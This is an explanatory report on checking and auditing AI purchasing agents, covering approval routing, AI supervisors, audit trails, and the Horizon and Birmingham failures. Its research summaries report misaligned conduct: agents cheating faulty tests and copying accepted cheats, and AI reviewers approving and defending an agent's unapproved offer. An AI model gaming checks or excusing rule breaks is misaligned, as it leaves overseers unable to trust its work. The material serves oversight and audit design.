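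Routing orders by value, novelty and reversibility gives the planner more time for the ones that most need review. A high value raises the possible loss, and a new supplier or an unusual quantity raises the chance of an error. Reversibility determines how soon someone has to check. An order that can be cancelled for free until Friday can be checked on Thursday, but a payment to a new bank account has to be checked before the money leaves. If the planner reviews 40 of 400 orders instead of all of them, the same 6 hours and 40 minutes of work allows ten minutes per order instead of one.

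Routing by value misses small errors that add up. An agent that wrongly orders £90 of stock for each of 300 products spends £27,000 without any order exceeding a £100 limit, so the company needs limits on daily totals as well as on single orders. Routing by novelty would miss the coffee order with the wrong delivery time, because it looks like all the coffee orders before it. A planner could also check ten of the unrouted orders at random each day. If 1% of them are wrong, the planner would come across a wrong one about every ten days, and would then need the time and the data to recognise it.

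Waiting for approval can also do harm. The reorder point of 130 packs of coffee allows for a five-day delivery. If every order waits a day for a signature, the coffee arrives a day late, just as it did when the ERP system listed 4 days instead of 5. The shop can add the extra day to the delivery time, which raises the reorder point to 20 × 6 + 30 = 150, or let routine orders go out if nobody has answered by a set hour.

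### When planners improve a forecast

Approvers often change a number instead of accepting or refusing it. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) measured how well this works at a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. It covers 66,068 cases, each with the software's forecast, the planners' final forecast and the actual sales. The three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, and the retailer changed about 9%.

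At the manufacturers, the results depended heavily on the direction of the change:

| Planners' change | Forecasts | Average error before | Average error after | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upwards | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34% |
| Downwards | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28% |

A change is in the wrong direction if, for example, the planner raises a forecast from 600 to 650 and the company sells 580. The median error fell slightly even for upward changes, from 20.2% to 17.6%, which suggests that a minority of very bad changes caused most of the loss of accuracy.

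Large changes helped more than small ones. Among upward changes, 74% of the larger ones were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones, which is little better than chance. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, suggest that making a large change takes courage, so planners do it only when they have solid information, such as news of a promotion. Planners seemed to make many of the small changes to show they were doing their job. Fildes and Goodwin blame the poor upward changes on optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage.

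Together, the changes reduced the manufacturers' average error by 3.6 percentage points. A ban on upward changes would have more than doubled that reduction, to about 9 points across all 7,405 changed forecasts (3,392 × 20.3 ÷ 7,405). Fildes and Goodwin write that the reduction would have been over 20 points, but their data support that figure only for the 3,392 forecasts that planners lowered. A complete ban would also block good upward changes, including those for real promotions.

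The retailer's upward changes looked far worse, raising the average error from 32% to 65%. But what its forecasters called a forecast was often an estimate of how much stock would cover all but extreme demand, rather than a prediction of sales. If an ordering program then adds its own safety stock to that number, the company pays for the same protection twice.

The review meetings had problems that an approver of AI orders would recognise. A consultant told the researchers that people change more of the forecasts they see early in a meeting and, as they tire, accept more of the later ones unchanged. This is only an anecdote, but putting the most important products first takes no extra work. In a separate survey, 69% of companies said they recorded the reasons for changes. None of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively, so none could easily learn which reasons had been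 good.

### When overrides cost money

A more accurate forecast doesn't always earn more, so a test that measures profit is useful. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a car-parts retailer whose software recommended which parts to remove from which stores. For each part, the company followed the software in about 15% of the stores, chosen at random, and let its merchants decide in the others. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

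Within that average, overrides raised profits for products in their growth stage and lowered them for mature and declining ones. This is probably because the software has little sales history for a part that fits a recent car model, while a merchant may know that many of those cars will soon need repairs. For a part that has sold for ten years, the software already has most of the evidence, and the merchant's attachment to the product adds little.

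A company can use this difference without banning overrides. The fashion retailer Zalando lets managers override the algorithms that set most of its prices. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments there, covering more than 700,000 products. In the first, the company blocked the overrides it predicted would do badly, and profits rose significantly, according to the summary *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*.

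Overload can also make people depart from the software's recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied managers at the clothing chain Zara, who receive recommended prices for clearance sales. The business school IESE reports that most managers were more likely to depart from the recommendations when they had too many to deal with. An overloaded approver may therefore approve orders without checking them or return to old habits, and neither adds information to the decision.

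Human judgement is most valuable when the approver knows a specific fact that the software doesn't, such as a planned promotion or a supplier's strike. An approval screen can include a field for that fact and save it with the change. For example, "the café next door closes on Friday" is a good reason to raise a coffee order, unlike "looks low", and somebody can check the next month whether the café did close.

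### A second AI at the checkpoint

A second AI can read all 400 orders without getting tired. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested how well current models do this job and how well they explain a failure afterwards. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, with orders, refunds, internal documents, customer emails and stock in three warehouses. In a typical task, a customer asks for compensation for late deliveries. The agent has to find the current policy among outdated ones, deduct earlier refunds, avoid confusing the customer with another of the same name, and read a memo that has a dull title but changes the promised delivery dates because of a strike.

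The researchers let small, cheap models attempt these tasks and kept 62 failures that the same model tended to repeat. In the first test, another model read each failed run in full (66 steps on average). It was told that the run had failed but not why, and it chose one step and a replacement action. The researchers restored the simulated company to its state just before that step, carried out the replacement, and let the original agent continue alone. They did this five times.

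An agent sometimes recovers without help, so the researchers also ran a placebo. They returned to the same step, repeated the agent's original action and let it continue five times. The score is

gain = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the placebo

In one run, the agent's final email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Seven models replaced the email, which raised the agent's success rate from one in five attempts to five in five, a gain of 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent then failed every time. The agent had succeeded in three of five placebo attempts from that step, so the attempted repair scored −60.

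The best of the 13 models, Grok 4.7, gained 51.3 points on average. Its lead could easily be due to chance, because none of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model repaired. Replaying a random step without changing anything led to success 27.7% of the time, so without this placebo, a diagnosis could get credit for successes it didn't cause.

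The second test is closer to a real checkpoint. Five models supervised 87 runs, made up of the 62 failures and 25 runs that were going to succeed, without knowing which were which. The supervisor could step in only before an action that the agent couldn't undo: a refund, a cancellation, an email, a stock adjustment or declaring the task finished. It could let the action go ahead or, once per run, replace it. The net score subtracts 5 points for each intervention to account for the interruption.

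| Supervisor | Gain on failing runs, points | False alarms in 25 sound runs | Net score, all 87 runs | Output tokens per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 2 | 29.1 | 5,906 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | 3 | 27.5 | 8,660 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 1 | 21.7 | 1,732 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 8 | 19.7 | 1,766 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 3 | 18.1 | 1,008 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and its score was statistically indistinguishable from the best. But it wrote about 79,000 tokens per run, compared with fewer than 9,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The two best supervisors also reasoned the most before each decision.

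GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining failures, with a gain of 45.2 points, but was the weakest live supervisor of the same runs. The way it intervened may explain the gap. In 81% of its interventions on failing runs, it made the agent read a document or an order instead of correcting the current action, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. It also used its only intervention early, which left the agent many more steps in which to repeat the mistake. It might do better in a company that let it intervene more than once. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear gap, so skill at explaining failures is an unreliable but not useless guide to skill at preventing them.

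### False alarms when errors are rare

The false alarms did almost no harm in the simulation, because the agent usually finished its task anyway. They matter more in a company, where far fewer than 71% of runs would fail. If 1% of 10,000 runs would fail, a supervisor with Gemini's rates in the test would step in on about 95 of the 100 failing runs and rescue about 45. It would also interrupt 8% of the 9,900 sound runs, or 792. At a penalty of 5 points each, the 887 interruptions would cancel out the benefit of about 44 rescues, leaving almost no net benefit.

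On the same assumptions, Claude Haiku 5.5 would have a net benefit, because its single false alarm in 25 implies 396 needless interruptions, while DeepSeek would have a net loss. The difference between one false alarm and two or three is far too small to choose a supervisor by, but the calculation does show that a company has to test on many more sound runs than failing ones. The penalty of 5 points per interruption was also chosen by Canale and Soulis. It should be much smaller if the interruption only takes a second model a few seconds, and larger if it wakes a manager at night.

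All the failures came from small models that tended to repeat them. The researchers also looked for failures in a stronger agent, which passed 92% of its tasks at the first attempt, but found none stable enough to use. The test therefore doesn't show how well a supervisor would catch the rarer mistakes of a better agent. The supervisor also saw only what the agent had already read, so a false stock record would mislead both.

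### A manager with the same blind spots

Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were independent, but still 10% if they both missed the same errors. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) shows how two reviewers can miss the same errors in a real business. The company let Claudius, an agent based on versions of its Claude model, run small shops in its offices. In the second phase, it added an AI manager, "Seymour Cash", which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.

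The manager refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up the whole price instead of part of it. The number of discounts alone would have made the manager look strict.

An employee then asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius saw no problem, and the manager called the idea "Brilliant!" and drafted terms for 400 pounds. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Anthropic points out that the manager and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many deficiencies.

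Required procedures worked better. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before it answered. The prices and delivery times it quoted went up, but they became more realistic. Claudius could also now see what it had paid for each item and collect a customer's money before ordering. It still had no way to pay suppliers, so a person had to approve every purchase.

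The shops began to make money, but Anthropic had upgraded the model, the tools and the instructions, and had no unchanged shop for comparison. Its view that procedures were among the most useful changes, and that the manager may have been a hindrance, is therefore an informed judgement. The models are also old now, and a newer manager might catch the problem with onion futures. But if it runs on the same model as the shopkeeper, the two may still share the same gaps.

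### Ask the reviewer a specific question

Using a different model helps less than one might hope. In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models a day's work in simulated organisations, where other models played the colleagues. The 100 everyday tasks came with 566 written checks on what the agent had to do or avoid. The agents passed 92.8% of the checks they could meet alone with the information they had, but only 69.7% of those that depended on others, such as waiting for someone's approval.

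In 205 failed checks, the agent acted on a record without verifying it, for example by issuing a refund or approving a request without comparing the entry with payments, dates or earlier commitments. These were only about 3% of all failures, but an agent that fails this way would also act on a bad stock record or a wrong delivery time. In another 274, the agent relied on summaries or assumptions instead of asking the person who knew the answer.

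More reasoning cut agents' failures to take a required action by 30%, but cut their failures to hold back by only 10%. A company therefore can't rely on extra reasoning to make an agent stop at the right moment.

Five of the models then read 446 of these workdays and judged whether the agent had handled them well. Four of them objected to only 22% to 38% of the days that had failed the written checks. When they approved a day with a failure in it, they left the failure out of their explanation in 47% of cases. In another 39%, they described the action that broke the rule and called it right.

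In one task, an agent playing a television programming director offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed. This happened on two days, which the five AI reviewers reviewed a total of 30 times, approving every time. In 19 of those reviews, they mentioned the offer and defended it. The reviewers were models from several companies, so buying the reviewer from another vendor would not have solved the problem.

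A model did far better when it was given the written checks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash graded 150 days against them, and on 94.7% of those days it reached the same verdict as two human reviewers who had discussed the case. A company should therefore ask its AI reviewer "Has the sales manager agreed in writing?" rather than "Is this email all right?" For purchases, it could ask whether the goods will arrive before the customer's deadline and whether the supplier's bank details match the last invoice. The reviewer needs the original records to answer these questions, because the agent's summary may repeat the agent's mistake.

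### Rejected work can still spread

A reviewer who stops one bad action may not stop the next. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. Each problem had a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could honestly report the fault or submit code that failed. It cheated if it broke its instructions by writing code to produce the answer the test expected.

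Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could read a shared record of the other agents' earlier work. Among agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A later note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat, even though nearly all the cheats were labelled "rejected". This may be because the rejected code still showed them how to pass the test.

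Early warnings from an honest colleague reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One message naming the faulty test and the rule cut this to 12, and a second message cut it to two. But if the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for other agents. The rate fell to 39%, close to the usual level, when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

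The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and when it saw an accepted one, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates may be very different in a purchasing department. The closest equivalent in purchasing is the agent that marked components as received before the suppliers could have delivered them. If other agents can read that entry, the company should reject it, remove it from the agents' shared history, tell the agents which rule it broke, and keep the original where only people can see it.

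## What can an audit establish, and who is obliged to carry one out?

A company that keeps its agents' rejected entries can work out later what went wrong. In an audit, someone examines the records of decisions they did not make. An auditor can establish whether an order was genuine, whether the person or program that placed it had the authority to, and whether it followed the company's rules. It is much harder to establish that the order was sensible. If managers set a stock target that lets the coffee run out nine times a year, every order based on that target complies with company policy and passes the audit.

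### What an auditor needs

An audit trail is a tamper-resistant record of who or what took each action, when, and on what information. To check an order placed by a fixed reorder rule, an auditor needs little more than the stock level, reorder point, quantity and time. If an AI agent placed the order, the auditor also needs the model version, the agent's instructions that day, the records it read and the commands it sent to other software, because a change in any of these could have changed the order.

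An audit needs old values of the data as much as old versions of the model. Suppose someone corrects the coffee's delivery time from 4 days to 5 in May, and the ERP system keeps only the latest value. An auditor who looks at an April order in June will find a delivery time of 5 days beside a reorder point of 110. The reorder point will look like an arithmetic error, although it was calculated correctly from the wrong delivery time.

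*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed framework for assessing company agents, would also have the audit trail record the authority behind each action, the version of the policy that applied, and any action that a control blocked. In one example, an agent prepares a $75,000 payment. The trail should prove that the approval came before the money left, because a log that contains both events doesn't by itself show that the approval controlled the payment. Nobody has yet tested the framework in a company. Keeping all these records for a £90 order could cost more than they are worth, but Sure accepts lighter evidence where an agent can do little harm.

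To make a log tamper-resistant, a program can give every entry a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents:

fingerprint = hash(this entry + previous fingerprint)

Altering an old log entry changes its fingerprint and all the later ones. But someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should send the latest fingerprint to an outsider every day.

Separation of duties means that no single person can carry out every step of a transaction. A clerk who can both add a supplier and approve payments could invent a supplier and pay it. This protection is easy to lose with AI agents because giving one agent access to everything is convenient. Splitting the work between two agents doesn't restore the protection if one person can rewrite the instructions of both. Each agent also needs its own account, or its actions will be recorded in the audit trail under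 the login of the clerk whose account it used.

The auditor also needs records that the company's software did not write, such as bank statements. Auditors often ask suppliers directly how much the company owes them, because a supplier's ledger is hard for the company's staff or agents to edit.

### How many orders to check

Auditors usually check a random sample. If a share *p* of all orders is wrong, the chance that *n* random orders are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, that has to fall to 5%, which gives

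n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, an auditor needs to check 299 records if the error rate is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. These numbers are almost the same whether the company has 100,000 orders or ten million. But a clean sample of 299 only shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%, so a million orders could still include nearly 10,000 wrong ones. These figures also assume that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. An auditor who misses half of them needs 598 records at the 1% error rate.

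If orders are sampled at random, a £90 order is as likely to be checked as a £40,000 one. Auditors who care most about large losses can weight the sample by money, so that every pound has the same chance of selection. Suppose a company has 10,000 orders worth £10 million and the auditor can check 300. The auditor starts at a random point, counts through the ledger pound by pound, and checks the order containing each 33,333rd pound. Any order larger than £33,333 is certain to be in the sample.

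| Fault | Chance of appearing in 300 random orders | Chance of appearing in a sample weighted by money |
|---|---|---|
| One invented order for £40,000 | 3% | 100% |
| 300 wrong orders of £90 each | over 99.9% | 56% |
| An order that the system should have placed but didn't | 0% | 0% |

Sampling orders therefore makes it easier to catch an agent that repeatedly makes the same small mistake, while sampling by monetary value makes it easier to catch a single large fraud. A company concerned about both risks needs to use both methods.

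Neither sample can include the honey order that the ordering program never placed. To detect the omission, the auditor has to start by checking shelves at random and then ask for the orders that should have filled them.

### Whole logs and old decisions

Process mining rebuilds the actual workflow from logs. For each event, the program needs to know which order it belonged to, what happened and when. It puts each order's events in sequence and counts how many orders followed each path. For 10,000 orders, the result might be:

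| Path | Orders |
|---|---|
| Order, approval, delivery, invoice, payment | 9,640 |
| Order, delivery, approval, invoice, payment | 210 |
| Order, approval, invoice, payment, delivery | 120 |
| Invoice, order, approval, delivery, payment | 30 |

In 210 cases the goods arrived before anyone gave approval, so the approval can't have stopped anything. In 30 cases somebody wrote the order after the invoice came in, perhaps to make the two match. The times between steps are also informative, since a planner who approves 400 orders in 20 minutes spends an average of three seconds on each.

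Process mining covers every order in the log, not just a sample, but it checks the path an order took more than the order's content. For example, the coffee order with the wrong delivery time follows the first path exactly. Telephone calls don't appear in the log, and if the warehouse's clock runs ten minutes behind the office's, some steps will seem to have happened in the wrong order.

An auditor can also rerun a past decision on a copy of the systems, with the data restored to their state on that day. A fixed rule must give the same order again, and if it doesn't, the audit trail is incomplete or false. An agent's orders vary, so the auditor has to rerun the decision many times. Suppose an agent ordered 40 cases, but 50 reruns all produce orders of between 10 and 16. The original order could have been a rare accident, but the auditor can be 95% confident that an order like it has less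 than a 6% chance of occurring. The trail is more likely missing something, such as an email the agent read or a change the vendor made to the model.

Once the reruns match the original, the auditor can change one input at a time to find the cause, much as the replay experiments on failing agents changed one action. Reruns may be impossible if the vendor has withdrawn the old model, and companies that rent a model seldom control when that happens. The agent's written reasons are a poor substitute because they may not reflect what determined the decision.

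### Horizon: checking people against a faulty record

In 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting and stocktaking system supplied by Fujitsu. The subpostmasters who ran most branches regularly counted their cash and compared it with Horizon's figure. If the cash was short, the Post Office held them liable for the difference, and prosecuted many for theft or false accounting. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at about 1,000, while BBC News reports that more than 900 people were wrongly accused.

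Many of the shortfalls were the cash equivalent of phantom stock, money that Horizon recorded but the branch did not have. In 2015, a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded the arrival of £8,000. The screen did not clear, and each press of the key recorded the money again, until Horizon showed £32,000 and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu looked for other cases and found more than 100, going back five years.

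A difference between the cash and the record shows that something is wrong, but not whether the error is in the cash or the record. To find out, an auditor would have needed Fujitsu's log of known errors, the full transaction data, and a record of every change that Fujitsu staff had made to branch accounts. Subpostmasters saw none of these. Horizon gave them a limited set of reports, and many recall the helpline telling them that nobody else had the problem.

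Some people inside both the Post Office and Fujitsu knew that Horizon had faults. Notes of a 2010 meeting describe a fault that had affected dozens of branches, and record a warning that publicity could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. One remedy discussed was for Fujitsu to enter a figure directly into the branch accounts. The Post Office nevertheless denied for years that anyone could change a branch's accounts remotely. For a long time, the logs of such access showed that a privileged user had logged on but not what that user had changed.

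The Post Office's auditors visited branches, counted the cash and compared it with Horizon's figures. These audits tested the subpostmaster and assumed that the software was right. The firm that audited the company's accounts warned in 2011 about weak controls over Fujitsu's access, but a financial audit looks for errors big enough to distort the accounts of the whole company. A £24,000 error could ruin a subpostmaster but be far too small to matter in such an audit. The Post Office also separated duties badly, since it investigated the shortfalls, brought most of the prosecutions and received the money recovered.

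The law of evidence made faults in Horizon harder to prove. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule, partly because it was hard to satisfy for complex systems, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. A subpostmaster therefore needed evidence of a fault to challenge Horizon, but the best evidence was in an error log that only Fujitsu and the Post Office could consult.

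The High Court resolved this circular problem in a civil case with 555 claimants, because it could order the two organisations to hand over the log and have experts study it. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust", that bugs had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu could alter branch accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's problems and had breached its duty as a prosecutor to disclose them.

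The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry started in September 2020 and became statutory in June 2021, according to its timeline (2025). It could then compel witnesses to testify. The inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) summarises the first part of the final report, which covers the harm to people and their compensation. The inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, called the ordeal "disastrous" and concluded that a number of senior staff knew, or should have known, that the older version of Horizon could make errors.

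The rest of the report is late. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, a journalist's account, gave September 2026 as the earliest possible date and described even that as unlikely. It also says the police are waiting for the report before they recommend charges. The headlines in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* up to 1 December 2026 include a police announcement about 15 suspects, but none announces the final report's publication.

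Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by an Act of May 2024 but did not change the presumption that computers work correctly. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it for criminal cases. A new rule would need careful limits, because requiring proof that every computer record is reliable would also cover text messages and parking tickets. A narrower option is to require the owner of a disputed system to hand over its error logs and change history, the kind of evidence that finally settled the Horizon case.

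### Birmingham: accounts that nobody could audit

Fujitsu had an error log that subpostmasters couldn't see, but at Birmingham City Council, which serves more than 1.1 million people, some of the records an auditor needs did not exist. On 11 April 2022 the council replaced its old SAP system with Oracle Fusion, an ERP system for finance, staffing and purchasing. *Value for money and accountability* (Brackley and Leaver, 2024) reports that the council did not run the two systems in parallel, and that the new one at first had no audit trail. The new set-up also lacked separation of duties, which exposed the council to fraud. *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that the audit trails for detecting fraud stayed off for more than 18 months.

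The council's custom-built bank reconciliation tool, which was supposed to match its ledger with its bank statements, did not work. If a household paid £500 in council tax and the system couldn't match the payment to the household, the household would still appear to owe the money. Staff couldn't safely chase unpaid tax, because they couldn't tell who had paid. As Brackley and Leaver recount, the council could not trace tens of thousands of cash transactions to the accounts, and temporary staff had to correct more than 70,000 errors by hand. The council's departments received no budget monitoring reports for two financial years.

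People outside the finance department soon felt the effects. Headteachers waited months to learn their budgets, and bailiffs threatened action over unpaid bills, according to Schools Week's *Birmingham withdraws schools from £100m IT system*. Yet Brackley and Leaver found that officials largely kept the problem from councillors and the public for more than a year.

English law gives a council's external auditor an unusual power to issue a report in the public interest. Anyone may inspect and copy the report, and the council must discuss it at a meeting, as Birmingham City Council's *Notice of Public Interest Report* (2025) sets out. Birmingham's auditor, Grant Thornton, issued its 66-page report in February 2025, nearly three years after the system's launch.

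The auditor found that the committee that approved the launch had not properly understood the risks. Computing's *Catastrophic Birmingham City Council Oracle Fusion deployment went live* quotes its view that senior officers and suppliers' staff had conflicting priorities, including their own reputations, which probably made them reluctant to challenge the plan. Problems appeared only in the detail of progress reports. The auditor also described a culture in which bad news was unwelcome or officers were uncomfortable giving it, according to Computer Weekly's *Auditor*. Novaknown adds that the council had not tested four core parts of the system at all before launch: the main ledger, the bills it pays, the money it is owed, and bank reconciliation.

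A signed record can also mislead an auditor. In October 2022 the council signed certificates stating that two suppliers had completed their work, although many issues were still outstanding. When the council later challenged the work, one supplier produced the certificates in its defence. Grant Thornton's conclusions about the suppliers are in a separate report, which the council keeps confidential on legal grounds. By November 2026, no claim against any of the suppliers had become public.

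Accounts differ on how much damage the software did. Brackley and Leaver put its cost to the council at £216.5 million up to April 2026, made up of £131 million for the system and its repair, plus £85.5 million in uncollected taxes and abandoned savings. They consider the software a likelier cause of the council's effective bankruptcy in 2023 than the £760 million in equal-pay claims that officials blamed. Three trade unions commissioned their work, and the total includes the roughly £20 million that the council had always meant to spend. Grant Thornton called the software a contributory factor, not a fundamental one.

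A minister told Parliament that the £760 million was the independent auditor's assessment, but according to Brackley and Leaver, the auditor had never audited the figure or obtained the model behind it. Later estimates from inside the council were closer to £250 million. The auditor, Grant Thornton (2024), says that Brackley and Leaver's report gives a significantly inaccurate and misleading account of its role, but that its duty of confidentiality prevents it from sharing all the facts. Readers of an "audited" figure should therefore check that the auditor gave an opinion on it, and did not just mention it in a letter.

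The council decided to install Oracle again from scratch, although this could not recover the audit trail for the months when none was recorded. In October 2025 the government-appointed Birmingham City Council Commissioners (2025) reported good progress but warned about unfinished testing, poor-quality data and staff who needed to relearn the processes. The rebuilt system went live in August 2026 without any "showstopper" faults, according to the programme's director. That assessment comes from the people who built the system, so the next audited accounts will be a better test. By August 2026 the two attempts had cost £128.1 million, against an original budget of just under £20 million, and the new version leaves out the schools.

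### Legal duties in December 2026

Birmingham had to have an external auditor because it is a council. Companies have no comparable general duty to have their ordering software or purchasing agents audited. The laws that apply mostly protect workers, investors or the public, and cover back-office AI only where it affects them.

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. In the workplace, these include AI for hiring, promotion and dismissal, for monitoring and evaluating workers, and for allocating tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits. A program that gives the best delivery rounds to the fastest drivers is high-risk, but one that sets Saturday staffing levels from predicted sales alone probably isn't. Software that reorders stock, chooses suppliers or matches invoices generally falls outside the category, unless it serves as a safety component in something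 like the electricity or water supply.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most of these systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay was partly to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that turn the legal requirements into working procedures.

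From those dates, vendors will have to build automatic logging into high-risk systems. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee the systems, tell workers before using them, and keep the logs for at least six months, which is much shorter than the five years the Dalmellington fault went unnoticed. Vendors and employers will also have to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A rota that discriminates against a group of workers might qualify, but one that only wastes money would not.

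The EU's Platform Work Directive applies to companies that organise work through an app, such as food-delivery platforms. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, so a courier's rights depend on what each country has passed. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and must evaluate the effects of those decisions at least every two years. A human must decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can demand an explanation and a review. A supermarket's own warehouse staff have no such rights under the directive, even if similar software directs them.

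In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. If an agent matches invoices and releases payments, its permissions and audit trail may become part of that assessment. But the controls exist to keep the accounts accurate, so they can miss a bad decision that is recorded correctly. A company that buys £1 million of unwanted coffee has made no accounting error if it values the coffee properly, whereas phantom stock is an error because the accounts list goods that don't exist.

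Auditors also consider the size of an error. They often start with 5% of pre-tax profit as the threshold for a material error, one large enough to influence investors. For a company that earns $400 million before tax, this is $20 million. Software could lose such a company $2 million a year for a decade, and each year's loss would be well below the threshold.

Outsiders can learn from public registers that a system exists, but not how well it works. British central government departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them. Councils may publish such records voluntarily. A program that reorders printer paper would be out of scope for both. As described earlier, the US federal inventory has a gap for AI inside ordinary commercial software.

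### Who need not report a failure

A private company whose software orders too much or too little coffee generally need not tell anyone outside the company. The same is true of a listed company if the loss is too small to matter to investors. Suppliers that lose sales because of the error and the company's customers have no general right to an explanation. Outside the high-risk category, a vendor that finds a fault in one customer's ordering agent usually has to warn its other customers only if their contracts require it.

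Other laws may still require a company to report a failure if the software exposes personal data, a badly planned shift leads to a serious injury, or unsafe food reaches the shelves. The duty depends on the harm, so it would be the same if a clerk had made the mistake. These laws don't cover most silent failures, whose only result is lost money or poorer service.

A buyer can create some of the missing duties by contract. It can require the vendor to disclose known faults promptly, give notice of changes to the model, keep old versions available for reruns, and allow outside audits. A national supermarket chain could probably get these terms from a vendor that wants its business, but a corner shop would have to accept the standard contract, as the subpostmasters did.

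## When can an automated operation be stopped and reversed?

An audit can show which orders were wrong, but the goods may already be on a lorry. To correct the errors, a company has to stop the system and then restore up to four things: the program, the data, its commitments to others, and the staff who can do the work without the system.

Rollback means returning software, data or a way of working to an earlier state. Suppose an update makes an agent order too much coffee. Reinstalling last week's version takes minutes, if the company kept it, but this only prevents new excess orders. The database still lists the surplus coffee as on order. The supplier has accepted the orders and may have roasted the beans. If the company has dismissed its planners, it may have nobody left who knows how to order by hand.

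For the supplier, the company needs compensating actions, such as a return, a refund or a cancelled order, to offset actions it can't erase. The idea goes back to the Saga pattern, a 1987 database design that splits a long task into steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If step four fails, the program compensates for steps three, two and one, in that order. *POLAR* (2026) describes how several recent systems adapt the pattern to AI agents.

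No single measure restores all four things:

| Measure | Program | Data | Commitments | Staff and skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Old version still runs elsewhere | Limits the damage | Limits the number | Keeps them for now |
| Parallel running | Old version stays ready | Old records stay up to date | Avoids new ones while the new system only calculates | Keeps them in practice |
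| Stop control | No | No | Prevents new ones only | No |
| Backup | Yes, if it includes settings | Up to the last usable copy | No | No |
| Compensating action | No | Corrects single entries | Partly | No |

### What a slow discovery costs

Suppose an agent places 200 orders an hour, day and night, and 2% of them are wrong. Each wrong order costs £500 unless somebody cancels it, so the loss is 200 × 0.02 × £500 = £2,000 an hour. If nobody notices for seven days (168 hours), the total loss is 168 × £2,000 = £336,000.

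Now suppose that suppliers accept free cancellations within 24 hours. The company can then cancel the wrong orders from the last day, but not those from the six days before:

loss = £2,000 × (hours undetected − 24) = £2,000 × 144 = £288,000

The right to cancel prevents only a seventh of the loss in this case, but it would prevent all of it if the company found the fault on the first day.

The company also has to know which orders to cancel. Of the 4,800 orders from the last 24 hours, 96 are wrong. Checking all 4,800 at a minute each takes 80 hours of work, and the deadline for cancelling the oldest ones passes before staff finish. If the audit trail shows that the fault affects only one supplier, which has 5% of the orders, staff have just 240 to check, which takes four hours.

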